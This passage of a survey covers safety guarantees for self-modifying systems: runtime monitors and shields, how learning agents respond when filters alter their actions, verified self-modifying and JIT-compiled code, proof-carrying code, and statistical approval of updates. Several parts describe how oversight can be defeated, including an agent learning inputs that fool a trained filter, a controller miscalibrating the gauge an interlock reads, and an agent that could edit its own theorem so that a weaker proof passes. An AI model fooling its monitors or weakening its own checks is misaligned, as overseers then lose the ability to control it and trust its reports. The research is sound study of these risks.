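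In their version, the software learns from each takeover. It tries to prove that the backup would also have been safe from the state the advanced controller was heading for. If it succeeds, it adds that state to the region. Otherwise, it searches for a short series of commands that leads back into the region and adds them to the backup. The safety mechanism therefore changes after deployment, but the guarantee still holds because every addition requires a proof and the procedure for finding proofs stays the same.

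### What a monitor can enforce

A shield or a Simplex switch enforces a property by watching a system and intervening. Computer security has a theory of which properties can be enforced this way. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied monitors that observe a program's steps and stop it just before it breaks a rule. Firewalls and much of the protection in operating systems work like this. Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only *safety properties*, which require that some bad thing never happens.

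The proof starts from three limits on a monitor. The monitor observes only one run of the program, so the rule must be one that each run satisfies or violates independently of other runs. It can't observe future steps, so it can't allow a violation on the chance that later steps will remedy it. It must also act after finitely many steps, so every violation must be detectable by some definite point in the run.

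| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it by stopping the program? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send no message after reading a file | Yes | The monitor can block the message |
| Reveal nothing about a secret | No | It depends on what the program would have done in other runs |
| Everyone eventually gets a turn | No | Any wait so far might still end |
| Nobody waits more than ten seconds | No | Stopping the program doesn't stop the clock |
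| Nobody waits more than ten program steps | Yes | Stopping the program stops the count |

The ten-second rule is a safety property, but no monitor of this kind can enforce it. Schneider's condition is therefore necessary but not sufficient.

Engineers can often enforce a stricter rule instead. To keep a program from leaking a file's contents, they can block it from sending any messages after it reads the file. This also blocks harmless messages, and the strictest possible rule would block everything.

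In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) worked out what was missing from Schneider's condition by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. Roughly, a monitor can enforce a rule if every violation happens at an action it could have prevented. It can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure", because it can block logins. It can't enforce "deliver within three time units of a request", because the violation happens when the clock ticks, which the monitor can't prevent.

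This is why the interlock acts early. It can detect the pressure passing 8 bar but can't block that directly. It can block the command to open the valve, so it enforces a stricter rule and blocks that command whenever the pressure is above 7 bar.

Computability limits also apply here, in a milder form. Basin and colleagues prove that an algorithm can decide whether a rule is enforceable if the rule is described by a finite-state machine, but that no algorithm can do this for every rule described by a context-free grammar, which is a more expressive language. This is a difficulty for the people who write the rule, and it doesn't depend on the program behind the monitor.

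Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) showed in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* that monitors that can edit a program's actions, by holding them back and releasing them later, can enforce more policies than monitors that can only stop the program. Schneider had thought that replacing a bad step with an acceptable one made no material difference. For example, a rule might require a program that does anything to eventually perform an audit. A monitor that can only stop the program can't enforce this rule, because a program that hasn't yet performed the audit may still do so. An editing monitor can withhold every action until the audit takes place, then release them all.

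Such monitors can enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties, which are rules under which an endless run is acceptable exactly when it passes through infinitely many acceptable points. "Close everything you open" is not a renewal property when a program uses two or more resources. The program might always open one resource before closing another, so the monitor would never reach a point where everything was closed and it could release the actions.

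The method also requires actions that can be delayed. A monitor can't pretend to send an email and then see how the program handles the reply, because no one will reply to an email that wasn't sent. The valve's actions can't be delayed either, because a minute of gas next week can't replace a minute of gas now. A programming agent's actions are easier to delay, since a monitor can keep the agent's edits in a draft until the finished set passes inspection.

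### Conditions for the guarantee

Before relying on a filter for a system that changes, engineers need to establish four things:

- the harm shows in actions that the filter can observe and block;
- the model of the surroundings is right;
- a safe fallback exists;
- no change to the system can reach the filter.

A pressure limit easily meets the requirement that the harm be observable, but a rule about messages may not. Schneider warns that "no message after reading a file" works only if the definition of a message covers every way of sending one, including obscure ways inside the system. An agent that acquires a new tool may also acquire a new way to send messages, which the unchanged filter would miss. Where good behavior has no local description, as in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument, engineers have no list of forbidden actions to give the filter.

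The model can become wrong even if the software doesn't change. If the gas supply changes so that an open valve adds 1.5 bar a minute, an interlock that blocks "open" only above 7 bar will let the tank reach 8.5. Alshiekh and colleagues' proof covers only surroundings that fit their model, so the shield guarantees nothing after the first observation that contradicts the model. A robot can also make its own model out of date. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* points out that practice wears down grippers and that calibration drifts. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) addresses part of this problem. It adds a monitor that can trigger the switch to the backup when the system's behavior becomes too uncertain, and the backup is designed to tolerate some physical faults.

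Whether a safe fallback exists depends on the limits as well as the machine. If the tank had to stay between 7.5 and 8 bar, no filter could keep it there, because the pressure changes by a full bar every minute. Stopping can also be unsafe, as it is for an aircraft in flight. Restoring a robot's old software is not a fallback once the robot has broken something, because it doesn't repair the damage.

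Protecting the filter from changes also requires protecting its inputs. Schneider requires that the program be unable to write to the monitor's rules or memory, and that the monitor receive correct and complete information. A controller that could recalibrate the gauge to read 2 bar too low would defeat the interlock without changing the interlock itself.

A system may not even need that kind of access. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) cites an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a filter trained to recognize bad actions. A filter that compares a pressure with a fixed limit gives an agent much less opportunity to do this.

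### Learning behind a filter

If all four conditions hold, the executed actions stay within the limit. But if the system learns from the results of its actions, a filter can still affect how it selects them, because some of those results come from actions the filter altered.

Langlois and Everitt study this by adding one element to the standard model of reinforcement learning:

*P*(*a* | *π*, *s*) = probability that the system executes action *a* in state *s* when its selection rule is *π*

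Without a filter, this is the probability that the rule assigns to the action. With the once-a-minute interlock and a pressure above 7 bar, it is 1 for "shut" and 0 for "open", regardless of the rule. The expression includes the whole rule, so the model also covers a supervisor who inspects the rule before letting it act.

One of their experiments, Whisky-Gold, takes place on a grid four squares wide and two high. The agent has to reach a goal, and a bottle of whisky stands on the direct path, though the agent can walk around it. Moving over the whisky earns a small reward, but from then on 90% of the agent's chosen moves are replaced by random ones, which mostly lead away from the goal.

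Langlois and Everitt trained each of four learning algorithms on this grid at least ten times, and every run of a given algorithm ended with the same choice.

| Algorithm | Later action it assumes when valuing a move | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one available | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | One drawn from its own selection rule | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one the agent actually executed | No |
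| Evolution strategy | None; it compares the total rewards of whole rules | No |

The middle column gives the reason for the result. The first three algorithms estimate the value of a move as the reward it brings now plus the value of what follows, but they make different assumptions about what will follow. Suppose the whisky is worth 5, and the rest of the walk is worth 40 to a sober agent and 10 to a drunk one. Q-learning assumes that the agent will go on making the best moves, so it values drinking at 5 + 40 = 45, more than the 40 for walking around the whisky. Empirical Sarsa uses the moves the agent actually made, including stumbles, so it values drinking at 5 + 10 = 15.

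Q-learning correctly accounts for what each single action does, but it wrongly assumes that the agent will be able to carry out its later choices, much like the "ignorant" agents that Everitt and colleagues described. An evolution strategy doesn't make this assumption, because it only tests complete policies and selects those that earn more reward.

Langlois and Everitt also prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa end up with the values that would be correct if nothing ever altered the agent's actions. The proof requires the agent to execute every action in every state repeatedly, which a strict filter prevents. If the interlock never allows "open" above 7 bar, the controller gets no data on the result of opening the valve there, and the theorem doesn't apply to its estimate for that order.

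Developers may want an algorithm that ignores some alterations, such as a filter, because the agent then has no reason to work around them. They would not want it to ignore damage to the agent, which it would then have no reason to avoid. Langlois and Everitt recount that Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong found the same division among learning algorithms in 2016, when they showed that some ignore interruptions and others take them into account.

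An algorithm that takes alterations into account can lead the agent toward states where the filter interferes less, or it can adapt the agent's decision rule to get a better result from the filter. In Langlois and Everitt's analysis, Empirical Sarsa can respond only in the first way, but methods that simply maximize total reward can respond in both.

Another of their experiments shows an extreme case of the second response. An agent chooses among three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, and a deliberately perverse filter tends to execute the actions that the agent's rule is least likely to select. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always selected the best action but averaged −0.46 because of the filter. The evolution strategy learned a rule that selected the worst action 65% of the time and the best 2%, and it averaged 0.55. Without the filter, that rule would average −0.63.

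These experiments are tiny, and the proofs cover only learners that store a separate estimate for every state and action, so they don't predict how a large neural network would respond to a filter. But the cause applies to any learner, because it has to record something when the executed action isn't the one it selected.

Suppose the learning valve controller orders "open" at 7.4 bar, the interlock shuts the valve instead, and the pressure falls to 6.4 bar. If the controller records the action that took place, it correctly learns that shutting the valve lowers the pressure. If it records its own order, it learns that ordering "open" at 7.4 bar lowers the pressure. That is true only while the interlock works, and relying on it after the interlock fails would be dangerous.

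Developers can use this choice to make an agent account for changes to its actions. In Whisky-Gold, Q-learning would have avoided the whisky if it had recorded the moves it selected rather than the moves executed, because it would then have treated the stumbling as part of the environment. This works only when the alteration depends solely on the selected action and the state.

Alshiekh and colleagues face the same choice with shields that replace unsafe actions. One option is to punish the learner for the action it selected. This teaches it that the action is bad without causing harm, but doesn't guarantee that the final rule will avoid the action. The other is to credit the selected action with the reward the replacement earned. The learner then has no reason to avoid unsafe actions, and the best rule it finds may well include them. With either option, they say, the shield has to stay in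 place after training.

When the operator changed a single command to "shut", the controller's rule stayed the same because the controller didn't learn. A learning controller would have added the override to its training data, and the old proof might no longer have applied. The proof for the interlock would still hold, but a year without an accident with the interlock in place would be no evidence that the controller was safe without it.

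## Verified programs that rewrite their own code

The proof for the interlock doesn't depend on the controller. Without such a filter, engineers have to prove properties of the code itself, including code the system hasn't written yet. Researchers first did this in 1991 for toy programs, and in November 2026 for a small but complete JavaScript engine.

### Why proofs usually assume fixed code

An ordinary program proof attaches conditions to instructions, in the form

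{P} c {Q}

This means that if P is true and the computer runs the instructions c, Q is true afterward. For the valve, P might be "the reading is below 6 bar" and Q "the valve is open". A proof for a whole program chains these statements so that each Q supplies the next P.

The instructions appear in the statement as fixed text, but a computer stores its instructions as numbers in the same memory as its data. On an x86 processor, the byte 93 (in hexadecimal) is the instruction to swap the contents of two registers, small stores inside the processor. If the program writes another number over that byte, the proof describes an instruction that is no longer there. Most proof methods assume that nothing writes to the memory that holds the instructions.

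*Certified self-modifying code* (Shao, Cai and Vaynberg, 2007) dropped this assumption. As Myreen explains in *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* (2010), its method divides a program into blocks of code that may overlap in memory and may be added or removed as the program runs. A block has to be in memory only when the processor starts to run it, and the proof must establish that it is. Shao, Cai and Vaynberg verified many small programs this way for two types of processor, including some programs that generate code as they run.

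Myreen's own method treats code as data that is safe to execute. The bytes move out of the middle of the statement and into the conditions:

{P, and the bytes c are in memory} {Q, and the bytes c are in memory}

The presence of an instruction at an address is then a fact about memory like any other, and writing to that address changes it.

The words "safe to execute" are there because of the instruction cache, a small, fast store where the processor keeps copies of recent instructions. After a program overwrites an instruction, the processor may still run the old copy. Myreen's processor model includes the cache, which Shao and colleagues had left out. In the model, the cache can refresh any of its contents before any instruction, so the proof covers every possible timing. New code becomes safe to execute only after a jump that clears the cache. Intel's manual was ambiguous about which jumps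 clear the cache, so Myreen assumed that only one kind does.

### A branch that overwrites itself

Myreen used this method to verify a just-in-time compiler, a program that translates another program into machine instructions while that program runs. The language it translates has only eight kinds of instruction, which work on a stack of numbers. This program finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers:

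```
0: if the top two numbers are equal, go to 6
1: if the top number is smaller than the second, go to 4
2: subtract the second number from the top one
3: go to 0
4: swap the top two numbers
5: go to 0
6: stop
```

One version of the compiler translates code only when the program first needs it. It initially turns instruction 0 into this:

```
   compare the top two numbers
   if they are equal, go to L
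   call the compiler and request instruction 1
L: call the compiler and request instruction 6
```

The program starts with 6 on top of the stack and 4 below it. The numbers differ, so the third line calls the compiler. Instruction 1 isn't in the compiler's table of finished translations, so the compiler translates it and overwrites the call with a direct jump to the new code. The call and the jump are both five bytes long, so nothing else has to move. The program then subtracts, leaving 2 and 4, and returns to instruction 0. The numbers differ again, but this time the processor jumps straight to instruction 1.

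If the program had started with 5 and 5, it would have gone directly to instruction 6, and the compiler would never have translated the subtraction. The code in memory therefore depends on the input and on which branches the program takes in which order.

The proof relies on a condition that every rewrite preserves, so it doesn't have to list all the possible results. In the example, each of the two places must hold either a call requesting some instruction *n* or a jump to the address that the table gives for *n*. Both lead to a correct translation of *n*. Overwriting turns the call into the jump, so the condition is still true afterward. The condition also requires the compiler to remain intact in memory. For the valve, the equivalent condition was "any threshold up to 7 bar."

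Myreen proved that if a program in this language eventually stops, the compiled code also stops and leaves the right numbers on the stack. The proof assumes enough memory and a correct model of the processor. In practice, the result also depends on a small unverified program that obtains memory from the operating system.

### Covering code that depends on past behavior

*SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) surveys several later systems that handle richer languages. Jitawa, a verified runtime for Lisp, compiles each function before running it. CakeML is a verified compiler for a version of the language ML. Its Eval feature compiles new code while a program is running and installs it beside the old code, and the two can exchange values. The CakeML proofs extend down to machine code and include the code that reclaims unused memory. Like Myreen's, they depend on a model of the machine.

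| System | Language | Level of the proof | Property proved | Uses observed types? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myreen's compiler | Small stack language | x86 machine code | Correct results | No |
| Jitawa | Lisp | x86-64 machine code | Correct results | No |
| CakeML with Eval | ML | Machine code | Correct results | No |
| CoreJIT | A compiler's internal language | x86 assembly | Optimized code keeps its meaning | Yes |
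| SafeJIT | Part of JavaScript | RISC-V and x86-64 machine code | No crashes | Yes |

The last column matters because compilers in web browsers speed up a program by using its past behavior. If an addition has only involved small integers, the compiler produces fast code for integers and puts a check in front of it. When the check fails, the browser goes back to a slower interpreter that handles every case. If the compiler wrongly removes a check, an attacker may be able to corrupt memory.

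An attacker can choose both the web page's program and its data, so the engine generates code in response to inputs that nobody knew when the proof was written. Ebner's theorem covers this case, which seemed at the start to rule out certification. For every JavaScript program, SafeJIT never runs an illegal instruction, accesses memory without permission or makes a malformed request to the operating system.

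The proof has two parts. The first shows that a mathematical model of the compiler produces only safe code, whatever function it receives and whatever types the engine has observed. The second shows that the compiler inside the finished program writes exactly the code that the model would.

For the first layer, the compiler builds its output from templates, such as "add two integers and check for overflow". If memory is valid before a template runs, then either it is still valid afterward or the engine returns safely to the interpreter. Any combination of templates the compiler can produce therefore keeps memory valid. This includes programs that never end, since looping forever doesn't count as a crash.

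Some of the compiler's more intricate analysis doesn't need a proof. On RISC-V, an unverified analysis predicts which variables will keep the same type throughout a loop. The generated code checks these predictions before relying on them, so a wrong prediction can slow the program but can't make its results wrong.

Ebner also chose a design that made the problem easier. SafeJIT can install new code but, unlike Myreen's compiler, never changes generated code after installing it, and memory is never writable and executable at once. The theorem is also weaker than Myreen's, because an engine that got every sum wrong could still satisfy it.

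### The generator has to stay fixed

All these proofs concern the code generator. Nobody can inspect every program that a compiler will write, but its developers can prove that every program it writes has a certain property. The undecidability results don't prevent this, because they concern arbitrary programs, and a compiler's output has a known structure.

In the terms used for self-modifying systems, the compiler is the update process and has to stay fixed. If a compiled program could edit the compiler, Myreen's condition would fail at the first edit. This limits what the proofs offer an agent that rewrites its own harness. When a language model writes the new code, it doesn't work from verified templates and could write almost anything. A certifier could still prove properties of the whole system if the new code had to pass through a verified compiler or run inside a verified interpreter,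 but only properties that those components enforce on every program.

The proofs also depend on an accurate model of the computer. SafeJIT's first model of a RISC-V computer had no instruction cache, so the engine was provably safe in the model even though a real processor could have run old instructions from its cache. The model also assumed that the operating system would never assign very high memory addresses, which the engine couldn't store correctly. Ebner asked an AI agent, based on a different AI model from the one that had written the proofs, to look for unrealistic assumptions, and it found both problems in minutes. Once the computer model was corrected, the old proofs failed at the places where the code needed fixing.

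### Programs that arrive with a proof

If the generator is too complicated to verify, each new program can come with its own proof. George Necula introduced this idea, called proof-carrying code, in the 1990s. The program's supplier finds the proof, and the computer checks it before running the program. Checking a proof is usually routine, even though finding one can take a great deal of searching.

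Linux now offers a test of the idea. Users can load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a mistake could compromise the whole machine. A built-in verifier checks these programs but rejects many safe ones. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, describe a program that writes two records into an 800-byte space. The first record takes up *u* bytes, where *u* is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte *u* and takes up at most 800 − *u* bytes, so it ends at byte 800 at the latest:

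*u* + (800 − *u*) = 800

The verifier tracks the start and the length separately. Each may be as large as 800, so the verifier calculates that the second record might reach byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

With proof-carrying code, the kernel instead writes down what would have to be true for the program to do harm, namely that *u* is between 0 and 800 and the second record ends beyond byte 800. A solver outside the kernel then looks for a proof that these conditions can't both hold. The proof here has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. The kernel checks the steps and accepts the program.

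The kernel has to trust the checker and the code that writes the condition, but not the program's author or the solver. The kernel writes the condition itself because otherwise a supplier could submit a malicious program with a valid proof of something irrelevant.

The checker in an earlier version of this system was about 5,000 lines of unverified C. When Cai and colleagues tried to formalize it, they found 13 bugs. Some of its rules were mathematically wrong, and for some steps it accepted the supplied conclusion without checking anything. They showed that a forged proof could get an unsafe program past a safety check.

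The replacement checker, Keel, is proved to accept a certificate only if the harmful condition is impossible. It also never misuses memory, and it finishes in time proportional to the size of its input, so nobody can stall the kernel with an enormous proof. It still relies on the kernel's statement of the condition, a C compiler and several formal descriptions of how the software behaves. Keel may reject a safe program, as any sound verifier may, but in a set of 1,891 certificates it accepted all those the old checker accepted, plus 16 valid ones it had refused.

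This arrangement suits a system that changes often, as long as the system can't edit the checker. But every update still needs a proof, and until recently finding one took an enormous amount of work.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in collaboration with the company Theorem.

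The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these programs. Each proof shows that the compiled program would exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmers wrote into the code). This is narrower than showing that the libraries are free of bugs. The proofs hold for inputs under 64 MB, in a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor.

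The proof covers every input up to the limit, whereas a fuzz test tries only some inputs. But the proof doesn't cover functions that the test never calls, or an application that calls the library differently. A library that passes could also return the wrong answer, unless an assertion catches it.

The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site OpenNET. The article also reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a buffer. For the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method, Claude proved the stronger property that the code follows the published specification.

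Nobody needs to read 180 million lines if a sound checker accepts them. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) make this point in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* about their proof for xv6, a teaching operating system. AI agents helped write about 1.6 million lines of proof for 6,657 lines of code. Kaashoek and Zeldovich still had to design much of the structure, and their prompts were about three times as long as the resulting paper.

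### Checking again after each update

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that if proofs become much cheaper, people can verify far more software, and that it doesn't matter if a language model produces nonsense because the checker will reject it. The second claim seems right, provided the checker doesn't have the bugs that Keel's predecessor had. Cheaper proofs could also let engineers replace a certificate with each release, where they once had to make it last for years.

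SafeJIT is a small example of this. AI agents wrote both the engine and its proofs under one researcher's direction. They completed the first full theorem for RISC-V on November 6, 2026, two weeks after starting. They then added objects, a garbage collector and several faster ways of compiling code, and merged each feature only once the proof covered the engine again. By November 17, the main RISC-V features were in place. Each addition required replacing the old proof, which took days.

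Most updates don't require a completely new proof either. In SafeJIT, the proof for each function relies only on the specifications of the functions it calls. If an agent rewrites one function without changing its specification, the proofs of its callers still hold. Ebner also had the C compiler treat each code generator separately, so that changing one wouldn't alter the machine code of the others.

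Days may still be too long for an urgent security fix or for a model like Cursor's, which can get new weights several times a day.

People's remaining work is mostly deciding what to prove. At each milestone, Ebner checked that the proof had no gaps or unexpected axioms and that the statement of the theorem hadn't changed. The last check is easy to overlook, but without it, an agent that could edit the theorem as well as the program might make a difficult update pass by proving something weaker. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. Their employer, a verification company, sells this kind of expertise, but SafeJIT's missing instruction cache supports their argument. When an update gives the software a new way to affect the world, somebody has to extend the model before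 any proof about the new ability means much.

### No specification for a model's aims

Nearly all of these results concern memory safety or faithful translation, and both are unusually easy to specify. Memory safety doesn't depend on what a program is for. Ebner could state it without defining what JavaScript programs mean. In a translation, the original program is the specification. A verified compiler would translate a valve controller with a threshold of 7.5 bar just as faithfully as one with a threshold of 6 bar.

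A language model's weights are data that ordinary software reads. Engineers could try to prove that this software never crashes, whatever the weights are. If they succeeded, their proof would remain valid after retraining, as long as the software stayed the same. It would also hold whether the model tries to help its users or deceive them.

To certify the difference, engineers would need a precise statement of what the model is supposed to aim at, which a checker could compare with billions of weights. No one has written such a statement. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't supply one, and neither does limiting how far retraining may move the weights, since the earlier model's aims may not have been acceptable. In the Linux scheme, the kernel first writes down the condition that the proof must rule out, but nobody yet knows how to write such a condition for a learned model's aims.

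## Testing and statistical approval of updates

Since nobody can yet write such a condition, developers of learned models mostly rely on tests. They run each new version on many cases and release it if it does well. Testing works even for systems nobody understands, but passing the tests supports a narrower claim than a proof does.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose the engineers can't prove anything about a new valve controller. They simulate 3,000 days of operation, choosing each day's conditions at random and independently, and the pressure never passes 8 bar. If the controller fails on a fraction *p* of days, the probability of 3,000 clean days is (1 − *p*)^3,000. When *p* is 0.1%, this comes to

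0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05

A controller that failed in more than 0.1% of trials would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all, so 0.1% is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. (When no trial fails, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.) This is weak assurance for a gas tank, because it still allows a failure about once every three years.

The bound also holds only for days like the simulated ones. Suppose the simulator starts every day at a whole number of bar. The unsafe controller with a threshold of 7.5 then passes every trial, because the pressure always changes by exactly 1 bar. From 5 bar it climbs to 6, 7 and 8, and the valve shuts before the pressure passes the limit. From 5.4 bar it climbs to 8.4, which exceeds the limit. About half of all possible starting pressures lead to such a failure, and the 3,000 trials included none of them.

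Each new version needs its own 3,000 trials, so 100 versions would need 300,000. Cursor's programming model can get new weights every five hours, so it could go through 100 versions in three weeks.

Even 300,000 clean trials wouldn't give 95% confidence in all 100 versions together. The bound on each version's failure rate has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so about five of the bounds could be wrong. To be 95% confident that every version fails less than 0.1% of the time, the engineers can allow each bound only a 0.05% chance of error. That takes about 7,600 clean trials per version, or 760,000 in total, whereas the mechanical interlock needs no trials of the controller.

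Passing the test is weaker evidence of safety if the system keeps proposing versions until one passes. Among 100 candidates that each fail on 0.1% of days, about five will by luck complete 3,000 one-day trials without a failure, and a search for clean records will select them.

### How errors add up

Suppose that 10% of proposed updates are unsafe and that the check mistakenly passes 5% of those. Each proposal then has a 0.5% chance of putting an unsafe update into service. The chance that this has happened at least once after 200 proposals is

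1 − (1 − 0.10 × 0.05)^200 ≈ 0.63

If 10% of proposed updates are unsafe and a check catches 95% of them, the chance that it approves at least one unsafe update is over 99% after 1,000 proposals. To hold that chance to 5% over 200 proposals, the check would have to catch about 99.7% of unsafe updates.

This calculation assumes that the proposals are independent and that the error rates stay the same. If the system learns what the check misses, the real risk is higher. A later update may soon replace an unsafe one, but that won't undo damage already done, such as a burst tank.

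The engineers could make the check stricter with each proposal. For example, it might pass 5% of unsafe updates at the first proposal, a quarter of that at the second, a ninth at the third, and so on. The chance of ever installing an unsafe update then stays below 9%, even if the proposals never stop. But a stricter check also rejects more safe updates, and Scrivens (2026) works out how many in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*.

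Write δₙ for the probability that a gate accepts the *n*th proposal if it is unsafe, and *t*ₙ for the probability that it accepts the proposal if it is safe. Scrivens wants a gate to meet two conditions:

- the δₙ add up to a finite total, however many proposals there are;
- the *t*ₙ add up to infinity.

The first condition leaves some chance that no unsafe update ever gets through. The second rules out a gate that eventually rejects everything.

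The gates in question compute some features of an update and accept it if they look safe. Scrivens assumes that safe and unsafe updates overlap, so that any set of feature values with some chance of containing a safe update also has some chance of containing an unsafe one. A standard inequality then links the two probabilities:

*t*ₙ ≤ *C* × δₙ^β

Here β is between 0 and 1, and *C* depends on how different the two groups are. If each group's scores form a bell curve and the averages are one standard deviation apart, the inequality holds with *C* = 2.72 and β = 2/3. For the schedule that starts at 5%, *t*ₙ is then at most about 0.37/*n*^(4/3), and these limits add up to about 1.3 over all *n*. Even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept at most about 1.3 of them on average, no matter how many it tested.

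Scrivens proves that the accepted improvements have a finite total whenever the risk δₙ falls at least as fast as *c*/*n*^*p* for some *p* above 1, provided the two groups are not too different by a standard measure. If the risk falls more slowly but still has a finite total, as 1/(*n* ln² *n*) does, Scrivens concedes that the best possible gate may meet both conditions. Overlap therefore doesn't make unlimited safe improvement impossible in general.

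### The ceiling of 87 updates in a million

A second result covers those slow schedules too. If *B* is the total of the δₙ over *N* proposals, and Δ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, then the expected number of safe updates accepted is at most

*N* × Φ(Φ⁻¹(*B*/*N*) + Δ)

Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations from its average, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this. With a million proposals, a risk budget of 1 and a separation of 1, the calculation goes as follows:

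1. The gate may accept an unsafe update with probability 1/1,000,000.
2. Φ⁻¹(0.000001) is −4.753, so the gate has to set its cutoff 4.753 standard deviations above the average unsafe score.
3. The average safe score is 1 higher, which puts the cutoff 3.753 above it.
4. Φ(−3.753) is about 0.0000872, so about 87 safe updates in a million pass.

The ceiling rises with the number of proposals, but very slowly.

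| Proposals | Most safe updates accepted | Share of safe updates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 32.7 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 87.2 | 0.009% |

The figure of 87 installed updates applies if every proposal is safe, and the budget of 1 is the expected number of mistakes if every proposal is unsafe. If 10% are unsafe, the gate would install about 78 safe updates and 0.1 unsafe ones on average.

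By the same formula, a separation of 3 would raise the ceiling from 87 to about 40,000, and a separation of 5 would raise it to about 600,000. Engineers can sometimes increase the separation by testing more. If the overlap comes from measurement noise, averaging 25 independent measurements raises the separation from 1 to 5. Repeating the measurements won't help if the overlap arises because the features leave out whatever makes an update unsafe.

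In a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), Scrivens measured separations between 0.059 and 0.091 in three simulated robots. At 0.091, the formula allows fewer than two safe updates in a million. In a simpler navigation task, all 18 gates tested failed to meet the two conditions. One fixed neural network accepted 42% of safe changes but also 37% of unsafe ones, while a network that kept retraining rejected everything after step 42. Most of the gates kept making mistakes at a steady rate. This result is informative about ordinary classifiers, but it doesn't test how well a gate could do if its designers made it stricter on schedule.

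The theory also has practical limits. It assumes that parameters vary continuously, and its main theorem assumes that the two groups don't change over time, although a system that modifies itself may well start proposing different kinds of changes. Scrivens extends the theorem to changing groups, but only for risks that fall faster. Scrivens adds that a classifier may be adequate for a short deployment of up to about 100 updates with a generous risk budget. Scrivens also notes that the results don't apply if designers restrict changes so that safe and unsafe ones no longer overlap, for example by letting updates to the valve controller change only its threshold.

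### Accepting only changes near a safe point

Scrivens's alternative is a sound verifier that accepts a change only if it stays close to a version already known to be safe. It needs two numbers, the safety margin *m* of the known version and a limit *L* on how much behavior can change for each unit of change in the parameters. It accepts any version closer than

*r* = *m*/*L*

With a threshold of 6, the valve's pressure stays below 7 bar, which leaves a margin of 1 bar. Raising the threshold by 1 raises the highest possible pressure by 1 bar, so *L* is 1 and *r* is 1. The verifier therefore accepts thresholds between 5 and 7, the same upper limit the engineers found by algebra. If *m* and *L* are right, the verifier never accepts an unsafe version, so δₙ is zero and the engineers can use it any number of times.

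Scrivens presents this as the advantage of verification over classification. But the verifier is also a yes-or-no rule based on one feature of an update, its distance from the safe version. The inequality doesn't apply to it because the region it accepts contains no unsafe updates, which violates the overlap assumption. The proof is valuable because engineers can use it to locate such a region.

The region the verifier accepts may be very small. Scrivens compares the ceiling of 87 with about 500,000 updates for the verifier, a figure based on the assumption that half of the proposals fall close enough to be accepted. In the navigation experiments, about 19% of the random changes the classifiers judged were safe, but the verifier would have accepted fewer than one in a million of all those changes. It accepted all 500 proposals only when they were about 30 times smaller. All 500 were safe,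 so a gate that accepted everything would have done just as well.

Engineers can still make larger changes through small steps if they verify the latest version and draw a new region around it each time. In the navigation task, ten rounds of this improved performance by about 10%, but in one run the safety margin shrank from 0.357 to 0.050. When Scrivens added obstacles to a simulated robot arm, one of five runs accepted 6 unsafe versions in 400 checks. The method used estimates of *L* in that test, and an estimate that is too low makes the region too big.

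### The test on GPT-2

Scrivens also tried the verifier on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 124 million weights. The experiment changed only an adapter, a set of 147,456 added weights, after 30 steps of training on Wikipedia text. A version counted as "safe" if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below 32.6, twice the value of 16.3 measured after training. This tests whether the model still works, and a model could pass while giving dangerous advice.

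All 50 random changes inside the accepted region were safe by this definition, but so were 92 of the 100 changes outside it. The verifier accepted 50 of the 142 safe changes, or 35%. From these 50 trials alone, which had no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 6%. Any stronger claim depends on *L*, which Scrivens estimated from 100 random directions and multiplied by five as a safety margin.

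The estimate of *L* was 0.168, and dividing the margin of 16.31 by it gives a radius of about 97. Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53, half the overall size of the adapter's weights. The finding of no unsafe changes within the capped radius therefore covers a much smaller region than the formula would have allowed. The eight unsafe changes all lay at more than 1.5 times the capped radius. If any of them was within the radius of 97, the estimate of *L* was too low even with the safety factor.

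The companion paper repeats the exercise with Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7.6 billion weights. The verifier accepted 158 of 200 training steps by distance alone. At the other 42, the model was tested on ten adversarial prompts and passed every time. In a second run, with 50 prompts per test, the model failed 20 of 49 tests, and the final model also failed. The distance check saved a lot of testing in both runs, but a version accepted for being close to a tested one has no more assurance than that test provided.

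### Better scores and worse learning

Many self-improving agents keep a change because it raises a score. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) examines when such changes undermine the agent's ability to learn from data.

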